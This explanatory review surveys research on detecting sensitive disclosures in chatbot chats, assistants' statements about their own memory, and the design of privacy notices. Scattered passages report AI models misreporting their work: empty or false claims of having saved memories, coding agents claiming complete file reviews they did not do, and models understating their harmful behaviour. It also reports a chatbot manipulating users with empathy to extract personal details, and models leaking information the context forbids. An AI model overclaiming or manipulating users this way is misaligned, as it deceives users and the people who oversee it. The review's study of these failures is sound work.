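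A small language model can judge a whole text instead of searching for strings, and it can run on the user's own device. In *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026) had a large model, Mistral Large 3, rate about 200,000 texts on the five-point scale that Meisenbacher and colleagues used. They then trained a model with 150 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the large model's size, to predict those ratings.

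On new texts, the small model gave the same rating as the large one 74.9% of the time, compared with 45.9% for always guessing "harmless". Most of its errors in the middle of the scale were off by one step. Its agreement with the average human rating was 0.737, slightly better than the large model's. Its agreement with individual people was only 0.514, close to the 0.54 typical between two people. The small model is therefore good at predicting what people in general consider private, but no better than a stranger at predicting what a particular user considers private.

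### Large models with a definition

A larger model can follow a written definition, so a company could change what counts as sensitive without training a new detector. The system sends the model each message with the definition and an instruction to check whether the message fits it. Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,300 messages, most of them synthetic, by asking four models whether each message belonged in each of the 15 categories. They treated the majority view of three researchers as the right answer.

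| Model | Recall | Precision | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (small, local) | 79.6% | 43.9% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (small, local) | 81.7% | 68.2% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.1% | 64.4% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | 66.4% | 5.6% |

(The last column is the share of non-matching cases that the model flagged anyway. It follows from the paper's figures for recall and balanced accuracy.)

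The larger models missed few disclosures, but about a third of their flags were wrong. These errors are counted per category, and the rate per message could be higher or lower. It could be lower because a warning would still be correct if the model filed a divorce under "family" instead of "romantic relationships". It could be higher because a harmless message has 15 chances to trigger a false flag.

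Some of the errors come from the definitions rather than the models. Gemini's balanced accuracy was 97.1% when all three researchers had agreed on a label but 66.0% when they had split two to one, and the other models also did much worse on the split cases. The researchers could not agree, for instance, on whether a severe workplace injury was a traumatic experience. Legal wording doesn't remove the problem, because the two people who applied the GDPR's definitions in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* also sometimes disagreed.

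To give a warning that names the detail ("your diagnosis may carry over"), an assistant must identify the specific disclosure, not just its category. In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) asked three small commercial models to list every personal disclosure in 50 synthetic texts. GPT-5-mini found the most, 79%, but a third of what it listed was wrong. GPT-4o-mini found only 52%. Newer and larger models would probably do better, but a company might want to run fast, cheap models like these on every message.

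Models also tend to err on the side of caution. In the study by Meisenbacher and colleagues, people usually rated texts as harmless or mostly not private, while the 13 models tested more often chose the middle of the scale or above. A detector with the same tendency would warn about things that most users don't mind.

### The assistant's own judgement

The assistant can also detect sensitive disclosures itself while it answers. It can use the whole conversation, so an earlier message about a novel can change how it interprets a later one about lithium. The proposal to train the model that talks to the user relies on this kind of judgement.

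Researchers have mostly tested whether models can tell where information should and shouldn't go, a skill related to recognising a sensitive disclosure. Several benchmarks test this using contextual integrity. The overview in *Privacy Conductor* (2026) reports that models tested on one of them, ConfAIde, frequently reveal what the context forbids. It also reports that neither larger models nor deeper reasoning solves the problem for agents working with company documents. Training a model to reason about contextual integrity does reduce inappropriate disclosure.

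Wang and colleagues gave models a user's full history and set tasks that required only the user's preferences, such as a taste in food. In 16% of the answers, the models included exact private details that the task didn't need. The researchers' own memory system first works out what each task requires and asks permission before using anything private. With that step, the models never asked for permission needlessly, and they asked in 84% to 92% of the cases where they should have. An explicit check therefore seems to help a good deal, at least on synthetic tasks with clear requirements.

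An assistant that judges privacy well when asked may also fail to act on that judgement unprompted. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) describes a line of research on the gap between models' privacy judgements and their behaviour during tasks. For example, an assistant might correctly label the lithium message as sensitive if asked, yet say nothing about it while drafting the email. The judgement may also be fragile. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which used 493 scenarios from a benchmark called PrivacyLens, reports that benign fine-tuning (further training for a harmless purpose) can break a model's contextual privacy. None of these tests measures how often an assistant notices a disclosure when a user makes it, which is the figure that matters most for a memory warning.

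### Fiction, friends and hints

Fiction is a common source of errors because people so often ask chatbots to write stories, which was the most frequent task in a random sample of WildChat. Stories are full of names, ages and places, and a detector can't easily tell whether a character is invented or is the user's neighbour. Even when a detector correctly labels something as sensitive, the user may not want a warning. One participant in the FENCE study pointed out that a writer may very much want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic history, even though it is sensitive.

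Exempting fiction altogether would be a mistake, though. Mireshghallah and colleagues found many requests for sexually explicit stories, which can reveal the user's own preferences even if every character is imaginary. A detector that looked only for statements beginning "I am" or "I have" would miss these requests.

Questions on behalf of a friend are difficult because the friend may not exist. One text used by Loiseau and colleagues begins with a person "asking for a friend", aged 61, who had gone to hospital by ambulance that day. The large model rated it very private, which seems right, but the rating doesn't show whose privacy is at stake. If the friend is real, the user has disclosed someone else's illness. If the user is the patient, a warning about "your friend's health" would be tactful but wrong. In either case, the memory writer may record the illness as the user's own, much as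 one assistant described in the interviews by Taheri and colleagues attributed a client's details to the user.

Facts about third parties are easier to overlook when no one asks about them. People paste in other people's emails and messages, and the most sensitive line may be about the sender. A participant in the FENCE study noted that the label "personal identifying" encourages people to think only of themselves. Li and colleagues used one version of their detector for disclosures by the user and adapted it to find disclosures about anyone, which suggests that a detector needs explicit instructions to cover other people.

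The hardest disclosures to catch are those that no single message states. *CLEAR* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who mentions waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre that suggests they are in Melbourne. Details that are harmless alone can also identify someone when combined. Li and colleagues estimate how identifiable a person is by calculating how many people match the same description. For example, they start with a population and multiply by the share who are nurses, then the share of those nurses who live in Austin, then the share of that group who are pregnant. The estimates are rough because they come from a language model rather than real statistics, but the number of matches falls quickly with each added detail.

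Several messages can together reveal something sensitive that none of them reveals alone. A detector that reads one message at a time might not flag a psychiatrist's appointment in March, a question about lithium in May or a complaint about mornings in June, but background synthesis can combine them. A detector could be designed to flag every message that might contribute to such an inference. However, almost any message reveals something to a reader who knows enough, so the assistant would end up warning people about ordinary messages, such as ones about hook turns.

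### Why a good detector can still be mostly wrong

Even an accurate detector gives many false alarms if what it looks for is rare. The 2,050 saved memories in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* came from 22,971 conversation turns, each consisting of a user message and its reply. Of those memories, 144 (about 7%) contained special-category data, or about one for every 160 turns.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the turns that led to these memories and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which is close to the error rates per category in Xu and colleagues' test. It would correctly flag about 130 turns. But 5% of the remaining 22,827 turns is 1,141, so it would be right in about one warning in ten. The general formula is

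precision = (s × r) / (s × r + (1 − s) × f),

where s is the share of turns that are sensitive, r is the recall and f is the share of other turns that the detector wrongly flags. The table shows what happens as f falls.

| Other turns wrongly flagged | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 130 | 1,141 | 10% (about one in ten) |
| 1% | 130 | 228 | 36% (about one in three) |
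| 0.1% | 130 | 23 | 85% (about five in six) |

Catching more sensitive turns would hardly make the detector's flags more accurate. If it caught all 144 but still wrongly flagged 5% of the other turns, 11% of its flags would be correct instead of 10%. For a memory warning, the priority is to avoid flagging harmless messages.

The true rate of sensitive turns is probably below 0.6%, because Dash and colleagues counted turns only from conversations that had triggered at least one memory. Including other conversations would mostly add harmless turns and lower the share of correct warnings further. Li and colleagues found a similarly low rate when they searched 40,000 opening messages from two public collections for personal disclosures. They kept 166, or 0.4%, after removing sexual and non-English ones.

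A broader definition of "sensitive" would raise the share of turns that count as sensitive. About half of the memories contained psychological information. If all of those counted, nearly 5% of turns would be sensitive, and almost half of the warnings from the detector with a 5% error rate would be correct. It would also interrupt the user about once every 11 turns, often over something as mild as a preference.

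False alarms look worse when counted per conversation rather than per turn. The conversations in this data averaged about 22 turns. If errors were independent, a 5% error rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about two-thirds of conversations of that length. A 1% rate would do so in about one in five, and a 0.1% rate in about one in fifty. Xu and colleagues argue for tolerating some overprotection in a memory gate, since users can add back anything it wrongly leaves out. A needless warning is worse than a wrongly omitted memory, because it interrupts the user and may teach them to ignore the next warning.

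The detector's flags would be correct more often if it checked only the entries that the system had just saved. About 7% of those entries would be sensitive, instead of 0.6%, so with the same 5% error rate, 58% of the flags would be correct. This works only if the system saves entries during the conversation, which background synthesis doesn't do.

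## Whether the assistant knows what will be kept

An assistant that recognises the diagnosis in the email request still has to tell the user what will happen to that information. It can get this wrong without intending to deceive, because it generates statements about its own memory the same way it generates any other text. Those statements are reliable only if the assistant has and uses the relevant facts, such as the account's settings or the result of an attempt to save something.

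If the assistant wrongly says the system will keep a diagnosis, the user may delete a chat unnecessarily. Wrongly saying the system won't keep it is worse, because the user then has no reason to check the memory page and may go on to mention a hospital stay as well.

### The diagnosis in a saved-memory system

In ChatGPT's older system, the model that talks to the user also starts the process of saving a memory. According to Dash and colleagues in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, the model sends the text of the entry to a tool called "bio", the tool confirms the update, and the app shows a notice. When someone typed "I prefer work life balance", ChatGPT saved "User prefers work-life balance" and replied that it would keep this in mind.

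Any warning the assistant gives before the memory tool runs is only a prediction. If the email request triggers a save, the assistant can wait for the confirmation and then say, "I've saved a memory that you have bipolar disorder. You can delete it in your memory settings."

If the model hasn't used the memory tool, it can truthfully say, "I haven't saved a separate memory of your diagnosis." But it can't promise that it won't remember the diagnosis, because it might save it three messages later, when the user asks for a shorter draft. If ChatGPT can also reference past chats, it can find the diagnosis in the old conversation without any saved entry.

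### The diagnosis in a background system

With background synthesis, the assistant has no save to report during the conversation. The profile might later include the user's bipolar disorder, their difficulty with early mornings, or neither. Its wording can also change over time. In OpenAI's example, the memory "You're going to Singapore in July" changes to the past tense once the trip is over. The profile could likewise put the two months of late starts in the past tense but keep the diagnosis.

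The assistant could truthfully say, "Memory is on, so I may use your diagnosis in later chats. I can't tell what the system will keep."

If the user replies, "Please don't remember that," and the assistant answers, "I won't," it is making a promise about a process it doesn't control. The process may follow the request, but even that could leave a record of what the user wanted forgotten. OpenAI lists "don't bring up Stan again" among the preferences that memory should carry into later chats, and a system can hardly avoid mentioning Stan without keeping some record of him. An instruction never to mention bipolar disorder could likewise leave a record of the disorder.

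A week later, the user might ask whether ChatGPT kept the diagnosis. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers, but the answer, like the memory summary, can be incomplete. In the test by Jarin and colleagues, the answer covered well under half of what ChatGPT had stored. So an honest negative answer would be "I can't find it in what I can see now", which is a much weaker claim than "I don't have it".

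Whether a chat will be remembered also depends on the account. According to OpenAI, memory features vary by plan, region, platform and workspace. A parent may control a teenager's memory settings, and the newer memory system is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare. Even if the assistant correctly says that memory is off, the chat may still be remembered later, because turning memory on can bring in old chats.

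### Predicting what the memory writer will do

An assistant that can't observe the memory writer might still predict what it will keep. Dash and colleagues tested this with three models whose weights anyone can download: Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model received a user's message and some earlier ones, and had to write the memory that ChatGPT would have extracted. The researchers fine-tuned one version of each model on about 87 examples from five users and gave the other version only ten examples in its prompt.

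The researchers scored each prediction by converting it and the real memory into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then measuring how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction. A score of 1 means exactly the same direction. Average scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the model and the users' main language. The paper summarises this as about 60% similarity.

A prediction can score well for being about the right subject even if it names the wrong illness, so that result doesn't mean the models predicted 60% of memories correctly. The researchers' own ratings were more encouraging. They judged 78% of the fine-tuned models' predictions and 84% of the other models' predictions to be highly similar to the real memory.

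The scores also compare predictions with real memories only where ChatGPT saved something, so they don't show whether the models could predict when it would save. A model that predicted a memory for every message would usually be wrong, because ChatGPT saved one on only 9% of the turns in the data. For a memory warning, predicting whether the system will save the diagnosis matters at least as much as predicting how it will word the entry.

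Some memory writers may be easier to predict. The experiments in *Remembered as Brief* (2026) included chats about everyday tasks, such as organising a garage or planning a dinner menu, in which the user made a passing remark about anxiety, numbers or forms. A model then wrote notes for later use. One of the five models tested mentioned the subject of the remark in its notes 78% of the time, and the other four did so 99% or 100% of the time. Without the remark, the notes mentioned that subject at most 5% of the time. If commercial memory writers behave like this, an assistant could assume that the system will keep any sensitive disclosure. But the researchers set up these writers themselves, and a company may tell its own to be more selective.

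### Attribution Shield

Dash and colleagues used their predictions in a proposed tool called Attribution Shield. It predicts the memory a message would produce, alerts the user if the memory would be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

The paper reports that 94.4% of the fine-tuned models' rewordings prevented attribution to the user, or roughly 34 of about 36 messages. GPT-4o compared each original with its rewording and chose the one that attributed less to the user personally. Two of the researchers also checked the rewordings and mostly agreed, and they judged that ChatGPT's answers remained useful in about nine cases out of ten.

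The 94.4% figure doesn't show that ChatGPT would store less, because the researchers didn't report sending the reworded messages to an account with memory on and checking what was saved. Impersonal questions can also produce memories. In the same data, ChatGPT responded to a question about a line from Schopenhauer by recording that the user was exploring Schopenhauer's ideas, and it turned a request for bands like Nirvana into "User likes Nirvana." The reworded question about cannabis could become an entry about the user's interest in quitting. The figure also doesn't measure how often the alerts would be right or whether users would accept the new wording.

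Attribution Shield could still help with the email. The user could ask how to request later starts for a medical reason and get a good draft without naming the illness. Its predictions took well under half a second, so the tool could run before the user presses send. An ordinary assistant receives the message only after it is sent, when the diagnosis is already in the chat.

### How well assistants describe their own memory

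There is little direct evidence on how accurately commercial assistants describe their memory settings. The closest study, *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models make promises that their software can't keep. It gave four fairly small open models various combinations of tools and 293 requests, including "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish for next time."

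When the models had no memory tool and were not told what they could do, they made an empty promise or a false claim of success in 82% of their replies to memory requests. When they had a memory tool, they falsely claimed to have saved something in 10% of replies to all types of request. Llama 3.1 usually used the tool and made such claims in 2% of replies. The other three models used it less and made them in 11% to 16%.

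A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, made no false claims of a completed action in 5,860 replies, though it was judging its own replies. The problem may therefore be much smaller in the best assistants. But Tang and colleagues mainly looked for models that claimed to remember when they couldn't. For a memory warning, the greater danger is a model that says it won't remember something the system will keep. A model trained on years of text about chatbots without memory could easily make that mistake.

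Asking the model to predict its own behaviour probably won't help much, even if the same model writes the memories. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how they would behave in tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Their answers barely correlated with their behaviour (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Answers about AI systems in general predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as answers about the model itself, and frontier models showed no clear advantage in self-knowledge. Models also understated their harmful behaviour. None of the tests involved memory, but a similar bias could lead an assistant to say wrongly that it would never keep something personal.

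An assistant can also falsely reassure users by saying nothing about memory. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, two participants believed that memory lasted only within one conversation. An ordinary reply to the email request would not correct them. Zaman and Hoque illustrate the same problem in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* with a fictional user who mentions their age, job and a cognitive symptom. The system stores all three details, but nothing in its reply shows this.

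Assistants don't always correct users who wrongly expect them to remember earlier sessions. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who asked a model to redo a problem from an earlier session. The model asked for more detail without saying that it couldn't remember the problem.

Occasional warnings could make silence more misleading. If the assistant warns the user about a diagnosis on Monday but its detector misses a debt mentioned on Tuesday, the user may wrongly conclude that the system won't remember the debt. The assistant could reduce this risk by saying in its first warning that memory may draw on anything in the chat.

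### Four grades of statement

An assistant needs a different kind of knowledge to make each of the four statements below honestly, and each statement can mislead in its own way.

| Statement | What the assistant must know | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "This has been saved" | That the save succeeded, and what the entry contains | The save never happened, or the user deletes the entry and assumes that nothing else remains |
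| "This may be saved" | That memory can draw on this chat | The user can't tell whether the chance is small or close to certain |
| "Memory is on" | The current setting, and any exceptions for this chat, project or workspace | The information is out of date, or the user doesn't realise that it applies to what they just said |
| "You can review this in settings" | Which controls this account has, and what each one does | The control is missing, or the user finds no entry in an incomplete summary and assumes that the system kept nothing |

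The warning "This may be saved" is the easiest to defend because it is true whenever a save is possible. But it tells the user little, because it would be equally true of a system that saved something from 9% of messages and one that saved nearly every passing remark.

An assistant needs to know much more to say that something hasn't been or won't be saved than to say that it has. One confirmation can establish that the system has saved the diagnosis. To say that it hasn't, the assistant would have to know about every place where the system might keep it, and to say that it won't, the assistant would also have to know what later processes will do. A model should therefore be much more reluctant to reassure than to warn. In a background system, it is probably best to combine the last three statements and tell the user with the email that memory is on, that the diagnosis may carry over, and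 where to review it.

### Giving the assistant better information

The easiest remedy is to include the memory settings in the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. These could cover whether memory is on, whether the chat is temporary and which controls the account has. The model would then not have to rely on training data that may describe an earlier version of the product.

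Models don't always use such information well. When Tang and colleagues told the small models that they couldn't remember past conversations, the failure rate on memory requests fell from 82% to 56%. Explicit rules about what to promise reduced it to 28%, and a separate checker that had the model rewrite suspect replies reduced it to 14%. GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate started much lower, at 4.4% across all types of request, and fell to 1.7% with the facts alone.

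A model may also present accurate information too favourably. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) evaluated a chatbot that was given the text of companies' privacy policies and answered questions about them. The researchers found problems in 60 of its 368 answers. Some came from incomplete copies of the policies, but 12 repeated the policies' marketing-like language and added reassuring conclusions. A company that wants accurate warnings should give its model plain facts about memory instead of promotional copy.

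The model can check the settings to see whether the system could keep the diagnosis, but not whether it has. It could search the memory store to find out, but a search for "bipolar" might miss an entry that mentions only lithium. The search might also find nothing because background synthesis hasn't processed the chat yet, so the store would need to show when it was last updated and which chats hadn't been processed.

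The model would also have to report the search honestly. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the Tara Research Team found that coding agents that were supposed to review a set of files left some of them unread in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the final report claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. An assistant that checked the saved memories but not the old chats might likewise tell the user it had looked everywhere.

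The memory writer could instead send the notice itself after saving a memory. Jarin and colleagues recommend a short notice at the time of storage that gives the type of information, the purpose, the expected storage period and the risks. In a background system, such a notice would report what was saved instead of predicting it. But the user may have left hours earlier, and a phone notification that mentions bipolar disorder could reveal the diagnosis to anyone who sees the screen. The memory writer would also need a way to determine whether each later revision requires another notice.

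Finally, a company could make the storage rule simple enough for the assistant to state. But a rule such as "We don't store health information unless you ask" is true only if the software recognises health information every time. OpenAI's earlier attempt to steer ChatGPT away from saving such details let many through. If the assistant repeated a rule like that, it would falsely reassure users whenever the filter missed something.

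An assistant can more safely tell users what will be remembered when the rule depends on where the conversation takes place rather than on what the user says. OpenAI offers a project-only memory setting that prevents chats outside a project from referencing conversations inside it. If a user mentioned a diagnosis in such a project, the assistant could say that chats elsewhere won't draw on it, without having to judge whether it is sensitive. The assistant could give a similar assurance in a temporary chat, as long as the user doesn't save the chat afterwards.

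## When and how to warn, and what notices change

Even an accurate warning can come too late. The user with the email could learn before typing the diagnosis that it may carry over to later conversations, or only when the assistant brings it up a month later. A later notice can be more specific because the system has already stored or used something, but the user can prevent less.

Schaub, Balebako and colleagues (2015), in *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices*, sort the decisions behind a notice into four groups:

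- Timing: when someone sets up a product, just in time, when the context calls for it, at regular intervals, all the time, or when the user asks.
- Channel: the product itself (primary), another one such as email (secondary), or a public one such as a sign about cameras.
- Modality, or form: something to see, hear or feel, or data that other software can read and display.
- Control: a choice that blocks the user until they make it, one they can ignore, or one that sits somewhere else, such as a settings page.

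A just-in-time notice appears when the relevant action happens. ChatGPT's old "Memory updated" notice was close to this, while the newer memory summary is available only on demand.

### Five moments for a notice

The table gives a possible notice about the diagnosis at each of five moments.

| Moment | Notice | What the user can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the chat | "Memory is on, so I may use what you tell me in later chats. You can switch to a temporary chat first." | The disclosure itself, or any memory of it |
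| Before sending | "This message mentions a diagnosis, which may carry over into later chats. Send it, edit it, or use a temporary chat?" | The same, and the company need never receive the diagnosis |
| In the reply | "Memory is on, so what you've told me about your health may carry over. You can delete this chat and check your saved memories." | Further disclosures, and perhaps some later use |
| When stored | "Saved to memory: you have bipolar disorder. Keep or delete?" | Later use of this entry, but not of the original chat |
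| When recalled | "Something from an earlier chat might help here. Should I use it?" | This particular use |

A notice at the start of a chat leaves the user with plenty of options but little reason to use them. Someone who opens a chat to get help with an email may not know they will mention a diagnosis. Privacy policies have a similar problem. Apps typically show them once, at launch, and *Designing Reflective Thinking-Based Contextual Privacy Policy for Mobile Applications* (2026) points out that people struggle to connect them with later situations.

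In experiments with a history quiz app for phones, participants saw a privacy notice in the app store, when the app started, while they were playing or after they had finished. After a distraction or a delay, they tried to recall what it said. People who saw the notice during play remembered significantly more than people who saw it in the store. Rewriting the store notice improved recall, but people still remembered less than those who saw the notice during play. These experiments measured memory, though, and people can remember a notice and still ignore it.

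The reason given in a warning may also matter more than its timing. In *Explanation Beats Context*, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues studied phone apps' requests for data access and found that explanations influenced users' decisions more than timing did. A memory warning should therefore include the reason the diagnosis may carry over, even if that reason is only that memory is on.

A notice shown before the user sends a message can respond to what they have typed while there is still time to keep it from the company. The app or a browser extension has to show this notice, because the model receives the message only after it is sent. If the text is to stay on the user's device, the detector must run there too, which probably means using a small model that misses more disclosures than a large one. When the detector finds a disclosure, the app can also suggest an edit, as Attribution Shield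 does.

By the time the assistant replies, the company has the message. A warning can still stop the user from mentioning a hospital stay next. It may also keep the diagnosis out of memory if the user deletes the chat before background synthesis processes it, but the user can't tell how long they have. The safest place for the warning is probably a separate line above the draft, because the user may miss a warning placed after the draft and could copy one placed inside it into the email to the manager.

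A notice shown when the assistant stores a memory can tell the user what was saved instead of what might be. If it quotes the entry, the user can also catch mistakes in it. If the assistant synthesizes memories in the background, the notice would need a secondary channel. According to Campus Technology's *Research* (2016), Schaub and colleagues suggested text messages and emails for some notices, provided the user had agreed to them and given contact details. A lock-screen message could be limited to "Your memory summary has changed."

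When the assistant recalls a memory, the user knows the setting in which it would be used. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed users of AI companions and then wrote a prompt that gives a model four options for each memory: ignore it, let it shape the answer silently, mention it, or ask first. If the assistant asks, the question has to be easy to decline and must not reveal the memory. For example, if the user's manager can see the screen, "Should I use something from an earlier chat?" reveals little, but "Should I take your bipolar disorder into account?" discloses the diagnosis.

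One interviewee wanted AI companions to ask before using a memory. Others talked more about inspecting and correcting what the system had stored. Asking before every use would make ordinary conversation tedious, so it makes sense to ask only about sensitive memories that might help.

An assistant can also raise a subject by promising to avoid it. In one of the paper's test scenarios, a user had just finished an exam and wanted to celebrate. A model without the full prompt suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the fear of failing, which brought both back into the conversation. Two AI judges preferred the replies written with the full prompt, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points across 400 pairs of replies. No users judged the replies, and the advantage was unclear for two of the five models.

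### The assistant's own words or an interface element

A warning in the assistant's own words can fit the conversation. The assistant can leave out controls the user's account doesn't have, and it can answer a follow-up such as "What happens if I delete this chat?" It can also warn people who are using a product without a screen. But the model writes a new warning each time, so it may get the facts wrong.

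The warning also becomes part of the chat. If it repeats the words "bipolar disorder", the diagnosis will appear twice when the chat is later processed, which could make the system more likely to keep it. A vaguer phrase such as "what you've told me about your health" avoids the repetition, and the user will still know what it refers to.

A company can check the wording of an interface element, such as a banner or a panel, in advance. The element can include a button that deletes an entry or moves the user's message to a temporary chat, and it can hold a message back before it leaves the device. Its main weakness is that people often ignore it. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), a review of earlier research, reports that users routinely ignore privacy notices and security warnings in both laboratory and field studies.

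A company can combine warnings from the model with notices from the app. The model could detect the disclosure and send the app a machine-readable signal, and the app could then look up the account's settings and display the right notice with working buttons. The model would no longer need information about how memory works in that account, and could write one short sentence or nothing.

Spoken assistants need more care, because reading out a warning about a psychiatric diagnosis reveals the diagnosis to everyone in the room. A short tone, with the details on the user's phone, would be more discreet.

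The assistant's manner can also affect how much people tell it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 people. A chatbot told to seek personal details while offering empathy obtained significantly more of them than an ordinary chatbot did, with no significant loss of trust. A very warm memory warning might therefore encourage users to say more.

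### Ten students and a panel that held back their messages

Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo tested a notice that appears before the user sends a message in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026). They built a copy of ChatGPT's interface and gave ten computer science students tasks such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract. The documents contained names, addresses, Social Security numbers and other private details. The students didn't know the study was about privacy.

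In the first session, which had no notice, eight of the ten participants showed no sign of considering privacy, though they knew one way to protect it. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that in an earlier survey, all ten had said that people can protect sensitive information by leaving it out.

In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing certain identifiers. It listed them and offered to blank out each one, replace it with a fake or make it less specific. It also had shortcuts to the settings for memory and model training, and a button to send the message unchanged.

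Three students used the panel to hide everything it flagged, five hid some of it, and one hid nothing. The tenth hardly used the chatbot. Four also began removing details by hand before they pressed send. Most based their decisions on the task, for example keeping names when a summary needed them and removing Social Security numbers when the answer didn't depend on them.

The researchers had deliberately left health and financial details out of the panel's checks. Only one student looked for information that the panel had missed. Four others noticed such details, or realised there might be some, and did nothing, even though the panel included a note that its list might be incomplete. This is some evidence for the worry that occasional warnings make the absence of a warning more misleading.

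The shortcuts were better at drawing students' attention to the controls than at explaining them. Nobody had opened the privacy settings in the first session. In the second, eight students explored them through the panel and five used at least one. Only two turned memory off, and neither was sure what this would do. Seven saw reasons to leave it on, mostly that it saved them from repeating instructions or improved the answers. One student said she would opt out of model training, but left sharing on after reading the description in the settings, which matched ChatGPT's own. A memory warning can likewise lose its effect if it sends the user to a page that mentions only the benefits of memory.

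This study recorded what people actually sent, which makes it more informative than a survey, but it has serious limits. The session with the panel always came second, so practice or suspicion about the study's purpose could explain part of the change. The students handled documents the researchers had supplied, not their own secrets. The simulated memory held only the last seven messages, so the students' choices about it may not apply to memory that lasts for months.

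The second paper is mainly about what the same ten students thought and learned. Seven found the interruptions helpful. One of them said that if she had needed to go out of her way to use the feature, she would probably have sent her messages without thinking. Two of the seven also found the repeated interruptions tedious, especially when the panel flagged names that they didn't mind sharing.

The students mostly learned what they had practised. At least a week after the second session, all ten could describe hiding individual details, compared with three before the study. Only two mentioned turning off memory. The panel also included answers to common questions about privacy, but just two students opened them and one read some of the text. A memory warning with a useful button may therefore teach people more than one with a link to an explanation.

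### Tools that explain and tools that rewrite

When a user types something like a phone number, CLEAR, the tool by Chen and colleagues, shows the relevant parts of the company's privacy policy and a list of possible harms. Thirteen people tried it with ChatGPT and another 15 with Gemini in Gmail. Most said they would remove personal details or replace them with fake ones, although several in the ChatGPT group would have sent the real details anyway. One argued that other online services already had this information.

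These findings cover what participants thought and intended to do, not what they disclosed. Participants worked with invented CVs, and with old emails to which the researchers had added made-up private details, so they had no personal stake in protecting the information or improving the CV. CLEAR also couldn't detect health or financial information, though some participants wanted it to.

Chen and colleagues report that CLEAR improved people's understanding, but some of what people learned was doubtful. One participant first worried about hackers. After using the tool, he believed that government authorities would be able to see the data, and that vendors and OpenAI's customer service, training and analytics teams were "also gonna see your information". A privacy policy lists who may receive data, which is a much weaker claim. A memory warning could cause the same confusion if it listed everything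 that might conceivably happen to a diagnosis.

Rescriber, a browser tool that finds personal details and offers to remove them or make them vaguer, has had a somewhat more realistic test. According to Hadi Nezhad and colleagues, participants used it on one scenario from the researchers and on one conversation of their own that involved sensitive data. They tended to make a detail vaguer when the chatbot needed the context and to remove it when the chatbot didn't. This shows how people edit when they have a tool for it, but editing during interviews with researchers may have made them more careful than they would be at home.

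Making the diagnosis vaguer would work for the email but would be a poor choice for someone asking whether a new drug is safe to take with lithium, because a useful answer depends on the detail.

### A chatbot that asks whether to save

*Privacy Strategies for Conversational AI and their Influence on Users' Perceptions* (Leschanowsky, Popp and Peters, 2023) reports a larger experiment that tested the chatbot's own words. Participants recruited online used one of two chatbots. One asked for access to their credit card information to check their balance, and the other asked for their location so that they could order pizza. Neither could really access this data, but participants rated the scenario as fairly realistic.

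The 373 people who granted access then received one of four messages at random.

| Message | Share who chose deletion |
|---|---|
| "I will save your data for future interactions now, okay?" | About 11% |
| The same message with a 20-second wait | About 8% |
| A choice between deleting the data and saving it | About 36% |
| "Do you want me to delete your data from this interaction now?" | About 70% |

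(The figures combine both chatbots. The first two follow from the paper's regression results.)

The wording of the message had a very large effect on what participants did. The sensitivity of the data and people's general concern about privacy had no significant effect, and the extra 20 seconds had no measurable effect. Participants rated the chatbots similarly for privacy whichever message they received, so an offer to delete the data changed their behavior without making the chatbot seem more private.

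A company that wanted more deletions could copy the last message, but Leschanowsky and colleagues couldn't show that any of the messages helped people act on their own preferences. In the three groups that didn't receive the standard message, people's choices weren't clearly related to their trust, privacy concern or knowledge. Many participants may have gone along with what the chatbot suggested. If so, the high deletion rate is no better evidence than the low one that people made a considered choice.

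The message with two options is the best model for a memory warning, because it favours neither answer. For the diagnosis, the assistant could ask, "Should I remember this for later chats, or leave it out?" It should ask only if it can act on either answer, which is difficult with background synthesis.

This experiment measured a decision about data that people believed they had already shared, so it can't show whether a warning would have led them to share less. The exchanges, about pizza and bank balances, were short, and both ended without the service participants had asked for, which many found frustrating. Someone who has just received a good draft of a difficult email might be more willing to let the assistant remember why they needed it.

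### Earlier experiments on phones and social networks

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from a 2015 field study of phone users, cited by Leschanowsky and colleagues. Almuhimedi and colleagues sent participants notices about how often apps had shared their location, such as the one quoted in the study's title, "Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!" In response, 95% of participants reviewed their permissions and 58% changed them.

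These people were making decisions about real data on their phones, so the result is better evidence about behaviour than a survey would be. However, the notices had two advantages over most memory warnings. They gave a surprising number for something that had already happened, and participants had settings to stop it. The closest equivalent for an assistant would be "I've used your diagnosis in four later chats", next to a button to stop it.

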